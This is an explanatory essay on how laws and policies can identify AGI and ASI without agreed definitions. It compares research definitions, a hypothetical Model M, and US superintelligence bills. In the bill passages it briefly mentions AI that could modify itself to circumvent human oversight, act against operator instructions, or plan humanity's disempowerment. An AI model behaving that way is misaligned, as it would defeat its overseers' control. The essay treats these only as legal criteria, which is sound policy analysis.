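# Applying governance frameworks to AGI and ASI when the terms have no agreed definition

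## How a governance framework identifies the AI systems it covers

A governance framework for artificial intelligence is a set of rules, binding or voluntary, that places duties on the people who build, sell or use AI. It may be a statute, a treaty, a commercial contract or a company's own safety policy. Every framework needs a way to identify the systems it covers. A growing number use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds humans across most or all of them. There is no agreed test for either. When a company releases a new model, someone has to decide whether a rule about AGI applies to it, and it is often unclear who should decide and what evidence they should consider.

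When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). If a statute on AGI had been in force that day, an official could not have used his remark to determine whether it covered GPT-6 Astra, because Brockman reported no measurement and had no authority to decide the matter for anyone else.

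### From scope clause to duty

A rule comes to apply to a particular system in five steps. A scope clause defines which systems or companies the rule covers. A trigger is a fact that must be established before a duty takes effect. Someone measures that fact, and someone with authority decides whether the measurement is enough to establish it. If it is, a particular party must carry out the duty.

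The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, has all five. Its strictest part covers "very large" platforms. The trigger is 45 million users a month, so nobody has to work out what "very large" means. Aspen Digital, a policy programme with a handbook of legal AI definitions, likens this threshold to the computing thresholds in AI law. Platforms count their users, and the European Commission designates those that meet the threshold. Designated platforms must then carry out regular risk assessments and undergo audits. Companies can dispute the count.

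A rule can fail because it lacks a definition of its key term or a trigger for its obligations, though not always in the same way. If the text leaves the term undefined, courts in many countries will give it its ordinary meaning, as Maas (2023) notes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. The systems covered by an AGI statute would then depend partly on how the public uses the term, which a well-publicised product launch can change. If the text defines the term but includes no trigger, a company can tell what the law is about but not when its obligations apply. European and American law both treat this kind of uncertainty as a defect. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, cites the EU principle that people must be able to know precisely what their obligations are, and a 1926 ruling in which the US Supreme Court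 held that a law violates due process if ordinary people can only guess at what it forbids.

A trigger that nobody can measure is of little use. Schuett gives the example of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. No court could run one each time the parties disagreed about whether a program was AI. If the rule doesn't appoint anyone to decide whether a model meets the trigger, developers judge their own models, and a developer may have reason to tell investors that its model qualifies but tell a regulator that it doesn't. If meeting the trigger creates no duty, as with Brockman's welcome, the decision has no legal effect. The rule also needs to specify who has the duty. Aspen Digital observes that companion terms such as "developer" and "deployer" often determine whom a law covers.

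For AGI, the weakest connection is between trigger and measurement, because general ability is hard to measure. Drafters therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for general ability. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Maas lists this sort of advance clarity among the things that a regulatory definition might need.

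Proxies can stop serving their purpose, and Maas gives two examples. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a speed of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a weapon that travelled through space without technically entering orbit. A compute threshold has both weaknesses, since better training methods can make it outdated and a developer can deliberately stay just below it.

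### Where the terms came from

The people who coined the terms AGI and ASI were not drafting laws. Superintelligence is the older idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that would outdo people in every intellectual activity, and he expected such machines to design all later ones. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used "superintelligence" instead of Good's term, for any intellect well beyond humanity's in all the domains that matter, including social skill and general wisdom. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces this history and criticizes writers for often using AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably.

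In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future arms races, the physicist Mark Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. Around 2002, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. They learned only some years later of Gubrud's earlier use, which had drawn little notice. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel criticizes all three words: "artificial" suggests a mere tool, no real intelligence is ever totally general, and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is. He kept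 the term because it was better than the alternatives, which is a poor basis for deciding who owes a legal duty.

Regulators mostly use terms other than AGI and ASI. The EU AI Act regulates the "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model), which shows significant generality and performs many distinct tasks competently, and adds an upper tier for GPAI models with systemic risk. Other governments use the term "frontier model" for a model at or near the highest current capability, and several laws define it by training compute. AGI and ASI describe a machine's ability relative to people's, while "GPAI model" describes the range of tasks a model can do, and "frontier model" describes its capability relative to other models or its training compute relative to a fixed threshold.

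Maas prefers general-purpose terms for policy because examples already exist and the terms set no upper limit on capability. If that is right, the general-purpose rules would cover a future AGI without anyone having to declare that it had arrived. But the category alone would not distinguish AGI from much weaker models, so any extra duty would need its own criterion for when it applies.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

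The term "AGI" is ambiguous, because it has several rival meanings, and also vague, because those meanings have no sharp boundaries. A drafter who chooses one meaning still has to specify where its boundary lies.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Astra launch, lists four incompatible meanings of AGI in current use. They are based on economic value (OpenAI), learning efficiency (the researcher François Chollet), a profile of cognitive abilities (DeepMind) and the acceleration of research (Anthropic). A legislature can settle the meaning for its own statute by choosing one of these definitions.

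A definition can remain vague even after a framework has chosen what to measure. Suppose a statute covers any model that can do eight hours of skilled work without help. According to the Huxiu article, GPT-6 Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at an 80 percent success rate. The statute would therefore cover the model at the lower rate but not at the higher one. People could agree on what "without help" means and still disagree about whether the model is covered, because the statute doesn't specify a success rate. Whoever adds one will struggle to explain why it should be 80 percent and not 75.

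Schuett accepts that courts handle vague words all the time, but argues that vagueness is a matter of degree, that "AI" is already very vague, and that leaving the word to judges changes only who has to solve the problem. He expects any definition of AGI's generality to be highly vague too. Maas is less concerned, and points out that environmental policy is meaningful even though "the environment" has no settled boundary. But environmental law seldom makes a duty depend on whether something is "the environment". It sets limits on particular emissions. The comparison therefore supports using "AGI" to name a policy field, but gives much less support to using it to determine when a legal duty applies.

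### Covering too much and too little

A definition can be precise and still cover too much or too little, as "in orbit" did. It is over-inclusive if it covers systems that the rule's makers did not intend to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses systems that they did. Both are errors relative to the rule's purpose, so nobody can judge them from the wording alone.

*An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), by AI researchers at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, objected that the first draft of the AI Act would have classed almost all software as AI. Schuett is less critical of the draft. He calls its broad definition an "empty shell" because the substance was in two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses. On that reading, an overly broad definition does limited harm if the duties apply to something narrower.

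Under-inclusion is harder to repair in this way, because a system outside the scope clause never reaches the later steps. Schuett mentions definitions that require a system to achieve its goals. These would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, though regulators should worry about such a car. AGI definitions carry a similar risk. Maas warns that dangerous capabilities may appear in systems that are not fully general, and a model that excelled at cyberattacks and little else would fall outside a rule written for AGI.

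Schuett suggests regulating precursors, which are abilities that could lead towards AGI and are easier to define. His example is recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Taken literally, this definition also covers a chess program that learns by playing against itself, yet Schuett cites game-playing programs as systems that clearly need no regulation. A precursor may well be easier to define than generality, but this definition still needs a lower limit.

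### Model, system and service

A rule also has to cover the right object, whether that is a model, a system or a service. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents along with the academic literature, and found the boundary between model and system unclear in many of them. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and an architecture, which is the structure that arranges them. They define a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. A service, in the ordinary sense, is a system that a company runs for customers, with accounts, terms of use and monitoring.

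The set-up used to run a model can change whether it meets a test threshold. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an AI in unfamiliar environments without telling it the goal. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests. The model's parameters were the same both times. If a law covered systems that scored at least 90%, Astra would qualify on the second result but not the first, so the law would have to specify which set-up counts.

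Whether a framework covers a model or the application built on it can also decide who is liable. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had caused the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority faced the reverse problem in 2023, when it barred ChatGPT, a service, over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the data may have remained embedded in the model, which the remedy did not address.

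Whether a framework covers a model can change. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns researchers that uploading a model to certain repositories could make it a system under the Act and create legal obligations.

### Model M

Comparing definitions is easier with one fixed example, so this section uses a hypothetical AI model called Model M. The name refers only to the trained model, not to any product built around it.

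| Property | Model M |
|---|---|
| Size | 400 billion active parameters (those at work on any one piece of text) |
| Training data | 40 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) |
| Further training | 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) |
| Strengths | Outperforms most experts in mathematics, coding and cyber tasks; works unaided for a day |
| Weaknesses | Learns little lasting from experience; unreliable on some perceptual and physical tasks |

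By these figures, M's total training compute is a little under 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The example includes weaknesses so that M is hard to classify. Someone who judges by paid work done at a computer might call M an AGI, while someone who thinks general intelligence includes retaining what one learns would not.

Real models have a similarly uneven profile. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, whose tasks are closer to real office work. Astra can also invent its own notation while exploring an unfamiliar environment, but according to Huxiu, it discards the notation afterwards and carries nothing over to the next task. M's size is more of a guess, because leading developers seldom publish parameter counts or how much data they train on.

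## Research definitions of AGI and ASI, and why they disagree about the same system

Whether Model M counts as AGI depends on which researcher's definition is used, and few of these researchers had regulation in mind. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas separates three reasons for defining AI: building it, studying its effects on society and regulating it. A definition can work well as a research goal without giving regulators a way to decide whether a system meets it.

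### Paid work: OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also used the definition. The comparison is based on paid work, so the humans in it are presumably the people who do that work for a living.

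OpenAI promises in the Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a project that shares its values and cares about safety if that project comes close to building AGI first. The promise depends on this definition. OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Someone would therefore have to forecast whether a project will build AGI without an agreed test for what counts as AGI.

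The word "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, so a system that handled every desk job but no manual work might meet the definition by one measure but not another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, also finds the definition unclear about the quality of the work, the supervision allowed, the cost and the time. Because "systems" is plural, several specialised models might qualify together. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and that GPT-6 Astra had then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society cautions that what several systems achieve together doesn't show what Astra could do alone.

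OpenAI has defined AGI in different ways. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead of the Charter's "highly autonomous systems", which seems to require less independence. *Our vision for the future of AGI* leaves out work and describes systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A model that gave brilliant advice but never acted on its own might meet that description but not the Charter's.

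Wording can make a large difference to forecasts. In an expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The date for an even chance of fully automating labour was 2116. The forecasts are old, but they differ by 69 years for two descriptions that many readers would take to mean the same thing.

The economic definition is attractive because it measures something people care about. AI that can replace most workers will change society whatever anyone calls it. But economic value is not a mental ability. An employer may replace a worker with a system only because it is cheaper, and some human abilities have no labour market. The measure also shifts as AI automates work, because a task that software does for almost nothing soon accounts for less of the economy. Some forecasters avoid this shift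 by asking whether AI could automate more than 90 percent of the jobs that existed in 2025, even if employers have not yet adopted it.

### A grid of levels: Google DeepMind

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, explains that level of performance and generality are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models wrote clumsily about almost anything. Morris and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, had already built their *Levels of AGI* on this distinction. Their grid measures performance against people on a given task, and generality by "the range of tasks" on which a system reaches the required performance (quoted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

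| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso. A general system has to reach the level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the requirement. Morris and colleagues placed the leading chatbots of 2023 at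 Emerging AGI. Competent AGI corresponds to what most people had previously meant by AGI, and ASI is the general version of Level 5.

Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from AI as a tool that a person fully controls, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that acts by itself. A system's place on this scale doesn't change its place on the grid. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives a good reason for keeping the two separate: with the same model, tools and environment, a developer can still choose how much to involve the user. A company could let Model M work alone all day or make it seek approval at every step. That setting might affect whether the product was AGI under the Charter, which requires high autonomy, but not on DeepMind's grid.

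Morris and colleagues described what a suitable set of tests for their grid would need, but did not supply one. The phrase "most tasks" also doesn't settle how general a system must be. If the tests covered 100 tasks, a model that reached the median on 51 of them and a model that reached it on 95 could both be Competent AGI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality has only two values, narrow and general, and propose five degrees instead. That would separate the two models, but it would require defending four boundaries rather than one.

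A graded scale lets a regulator increase duties with each level, so less depends on a single announcement that AGI has arrived, though someone still has to measure performance at every one.

### Ten mental abilities: the Hendrycks battery

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reject economic measures because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. They define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they adapt the tasks psychologists use to test people. Their list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on about a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

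| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

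AI Frontiers attributes most of GPT-5's gain to image and audio support, better mathematics and a much larger context window (the amount of material a model can consider at once). Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only these two models in August 2026. The scores therefore describe AI in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has no published total.

The battery leaves out physical skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts sixteen broad abilities in one version of the underlying theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues omit six of them, including smell, touch and movement. They do test speed, with tasks such as drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, and they give it the same weight as reasoning. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and say they chose equal ones to prioritize breadth.

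The human in the comparison is also more accomplished than the definition suggests. A score of 100% requires mastering everything the battery tests, which is more than a college degree requires. Presumably many well-educated adults would score lower.

Anyone may grade a system. The battery specifies tasks and gives sample questions, and evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, so a developer can't pass just by training a model on one fixed set of answers. But two careful graders may reach different totals. That is tolerable in research, but a regulator would need to appoint a grader and provide some way to appeal.

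A test designed for people also may not measure the same thing in a machine, and Aguilera Briones points out that a century of use on humans doesn't establish that it does. For example, developers can make up for a model's poor long-term memory by putting a great deal of material into its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

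### How an average can hide a missing ability

Suppose System A scores 9 out of 10 on every ability in the battery, while System B scores 10 on nine of them and 0 on long-term memory storage. Both total 90%, but A falls slightly short of the standard on every ability, while B meets it on nine and cannot remember what it learned the day before. A statute that covered every system scoring at least 90% would treat them alike.

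Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning about a system that scores 90% but has no memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which cites GPT-5's total as 58%, attributes the problem to the arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability compensate for the absence of another. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be 90% for A and 0% for B. A program that failed every test would also get 0%, so the geometric mean would not distinguish it from B.

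None of this affects the definition as Hendrycks and colleagues wrote it, since a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every ability. The problem appears when a drafter finds 100% too strict and picks a lower number. Requiring a minimum score in each ability would better fit the idea of general intelligence, but it might make the regulation worse, because a developer could keep a very capable model outside the rule by leaving its memory weak. Counting successes has a related weakness. According to the AGI Society, the researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality, but the count doesn't show which two the system failed.

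Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile along with the total. In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a profile instead of a single score, according to the web article *google just rewrote the rules for agi*. A profile would let a regulator attach duties to particular abilities, but it would no longer give a single answer to whether a system is AGI.

Averages can conceal unreliability within a single ability too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the weakness in vision that the Hendrycks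 battery found in GPT-5 had not disappeared by November 2026.

### The full human range: Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, defines AGI by the full range of human cognitive abilities. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes his definition from July 2026. That month, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body to test frontier models. Under his definition, a system that lacks even one of these abilities is not AGI, regardless of its average performance.

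Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports a very similar definition from the institute, which Hassabis directs with Shane Legg and James Manyika. Their launch essay describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The directors say current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect the gaps to close soon. Legg, a co-author of *Levels of AGI*, said in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

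The definition does not list the required abilities or the level needed for each, and it does not specify whose brain sets the standard. Hassabis has suggested one demanding test, which Kanchwala calls the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. According to QbitAI's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), an AI would receive only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and would have to derive, without any hints, the results that Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

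Almost no human could pass the test, so it sets a much higher bar than ordinary human cognition. It would also be hard to apply to a product like Model M, whose training data presumably includes many explanations of relativity. To run the test fairly, someone would have to train a new model on old texts. If that model succeeded, the result would be good evidence about the training method but would not show whether M itself was AGI.

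### Exceeding humans: definitions of ASI

Hendrycks and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, adopt Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in virtually all domains of interest. Bengio also signed a public statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, that describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, along with strong public support.

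The three wordings are similar, but they can classify the same system differently. An AI that was far better than a typical person at everything but slightly worse than the best specialist in each field would not outperform "all humans", so the statement would exclude it. Bostrom's phrase could include it if "humans" meant typical people. If the same AI improved until it narrowly beat every specialist, it would reach Level 5 of DeepMind's grid, where any margin is enough, but it still wouldn't "greatly" exceed the best humans. None of the wordings specifies whether to compare the AI with individuals or with organised groups, such as a research institute with a thousand staff.

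These definitions describe an AI's abilities but not how it might use them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore list several kinds of AI that could matter strategically before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and "Recursive AI" could do all AI research without human help. A rule that applied only to superintelligence could miss Pandemic AI.

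### DAF-AGI, a procedure for judging AGI claims

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI), a procedure for checking whether an existing definition could settle a public dispute over whether a system is AGI. The framework does not add another definition. Its method comes from design science, a kind of research that builds and evaluates a tool for a practical problem.

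The user first records who proposed each definition and when, and groups the definitions by what they count as an achievement. The user then scores each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, with written reasons. The criteria are whether the definition has a test whose result competent people would accept, fixes a broad range of tasks before anyone sees the results, takes a clear position on autonomy, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time. The user does not add up the scores, because a total would hide the differences that the procedure is meant to reveal.

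A separate audit of authority covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones is concerned that governments may adopt a company's definition without being able to contest or change it, but does not treat a financial interest as proof that a definition is wrong.

| Definition | Agreed test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
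|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at selected tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks battery | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that no single definition of AGI is possible or desirable, received no full set of scores because it offers no threshold.

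Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim was a composite of arguments common between 2023 and 2025. It could succeed if the definition required only better performance on selected tasks. It could not be judged under the Charter without evidence that AI was replacing labour widely, and DeepMind had placed the systems of the time at Emerging AGI. The Hendrycks battery did not support the claim because it also uses a well-educated adult as the comparison but requires that adult's whole profile, including memory, which is a much harder test than outperforming the adult on many tasks.

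Chollet's approach also gave a negative result, but the evidence has since changed. The approach uses the ARC-AGI benchmarks to measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. Aguilera Briones relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry reached 24% on a private set of puzzles that people find easy. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a later version, according to the AGI Society. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. The benchmark's organisers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The "high" for an agreed test therefore looks generous, because a system can fail this test but no result counts as a pass.

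Nobody has independently tested DAF-AGI. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, scored them and constructed the claim, so it is not known whether a second user would give the same scores. Grouping the definitions differently did not change the main conclusion, but Aguilera Briones designed both groupings. The scores also depend on the purpose of the definition. Aguilera Briones wanted one that could produce a public verdict, and says that a regulator who wanted an early warning could reasonably accept more false alarms. For that regulator, a loose definition might be better.

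### Model M under each definition

Model M's expert skills and poor lasting memory pull the definitions in different directions.

| Definition | Does M qualify? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Possibly | Which jobs count, and how well M does them |
| Levels of AGI | Probably Expert or higher in three narrow fields; general level unknown | M's results on other mental tasks, and its ability to learn new skills |
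| Hendrycks battery | No | M cannot get full marks for memory storage |
| Hassabis's definition | No | People can learn things that last, and M largely can't |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Unknown | M's results on unfamiliar tasks, and where the pass mark lies |
| ASI under Bostrom, the October 2025 statement or Level 5 | No | M beats most experts, not all, and in only three known fields |

A verdict depends on facts if more testing could change it under the same definition. M's general level on DeepMind's grid depends partly on facts, because the description of M doesn't include how well it drafts contracts, teaches or plans a budget, which tests could measure. If tests showed that M fell below the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, we could conclude that it is not a Competent AGI without debating what the term means.

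More testing would not settle other disagreements. Everyone can accept that M retains little from experience and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Under the Hendrycks battery, poor retention alone prevents M from being AGI. Under the Charter, it matters only to the extent that it stops M from doing valuable work, and many jobs may need no more than a day's memory. The definitions also differ on physical tasks. M's clumsiness could count against it under the Charter, if "work" includes manual work. It does not count on DeepMind's grid, and it counts in the Hendrycks battery only if it also slows M's use of a computer mouse.

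The answers for ASI agree because M is far below the threshold. If M beat every human expert in every field by a small margin, the definitions would start to give different answers, depending on how large a margin counts as "greatly" or "significantly" better.

Suppose a company connects M to a database where it can store notes and look them up weeks later. M can now take on longer projects, so an official applying the Charter would have new evidence to consider. Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept looking up stored material as a substitute for integrated memory, so M would probably still fail their battery. The official would also have to decide whether to judge Model M alone or the system the company built around it.

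## Bills and statutes that name AGI or superintelligence

One American bill avoids the question of whether to judge Model M alone or together with its database by covering AI that has certain characteristics or "can easily be modified" to have them. Legislators can settle such disputes for their own statutes, and four texts from the United States and Britain show how they have tried. Three are bills about superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass or overpower people. A US executive order of September 2026 uses "super intelligence" differently, as a new name for AI. The fourth text is an American provision on AGI that is already law. In most of these texts, the clause that creates the duty is some distance from the definition, so a developer who checks only whether M is a superintelligence can badly misjudge its obligations.

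### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the US Congress. It defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics. An AI meets the definition only if it has all three or could easily be modified to have them.

One characteristic is autonomy. The AI must enable software or a device to operate effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives. The bill gives no number of hours or success rate. M works unaided for a day, and whether that is a long stretch depends on the task, since a day is long for fixing software but short for running a business.

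The AI must also equal or surpass people's cognitive abilities "across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour. Because matching people is enough, this requirement describes what many researchers call AGI, so the autonomy and self-modification requirements have to distinguish ASI from AGI. Whether M's poor memory disqualifies it depends on the word "including". If M has to match people at learning in particular, it fails, but if learning is only one of the domains that count towards "most", M could do badly at it and still qualify by doing well enough at the others.

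The remaining characteristic is self-modification, and its wording is hedged twice. The AI must "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". M writes code better than most experts, and its developer would struggle to prove that it could not plausibly modify itself in this way. But M cannot change its own parameters unless someone gives it access to them. Whether to give it access is a decision about the surrounding system, and because the bill includes AI that someone could easily modify, that decision may not make any difference.

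M is probably not a superintelligence under this test, mainly because of its memory, but its developer's duties do not depend on the answer. The bill imposes them on developers of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", which it defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, M's initial training took about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, slightly below the threshold. Its reinforcement learning added another 2 × 10^25. The bill does not distinguish between the two phases, so M appears to qualify, though its total is only about 16 percent above the threshold.

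M's developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy requested to run it, which could include M's code, training data and parameters. The developer could not deploy M until it complied, and each day of violation would cost it at least $1 million. The bill defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, so a company that kept M for its own staff would not breach the deployment ban. It would still have to take part in the testing if it had developed M for commerce.

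A system could meet the bill's definition of superintelligence without its developer having any duties. This would happen if a very efficient training method produced a system with all three characteristics using 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the bill's threshold. The developer of a mediocre model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^26 operations would have all the duties. The Secretary may propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. The threshold could therefore become outdated, as the export-control limit on fast computers did, and would be harder to revise.

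The bill uses the term "superintelligence" only in its provisions on study and planning. The programme must help Congress determine whether controlled AI systems could reach superintelligence, and develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case it seems likely to arise. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must recommend a permanent system of federal oversight and evaluate how close the tested systems come to superintelligence. A vague definition does much less harm here than it would in a criminal offence, because officials use it to write advice. The same is true of the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which includes any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions. Taken literally, that covers a chatbot that exceeds a word limit, but the only consequence is that the programme collects data on how likely such incidents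 are.

Supporters of the bill mostly value its disclosure requirement, which Congress could keep even if it deleted the definition. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomes the requirement that developers disclose how they built the most advanced systems before deploying them. It also approves of the bill's attention to superintelligence.

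LegisLetter's tracking page for S. 2938 lists two cosponsors and no action since the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in early September 2026 with a one-page summary. The full text had not yet been released, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The summary defines superintelligence as a system that meets either of two descriptions. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity,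 including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The text they introduced on 23 September replaced this wording. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), also describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. The new definition therefore drops "match" and replaces "a broad range" with "most".

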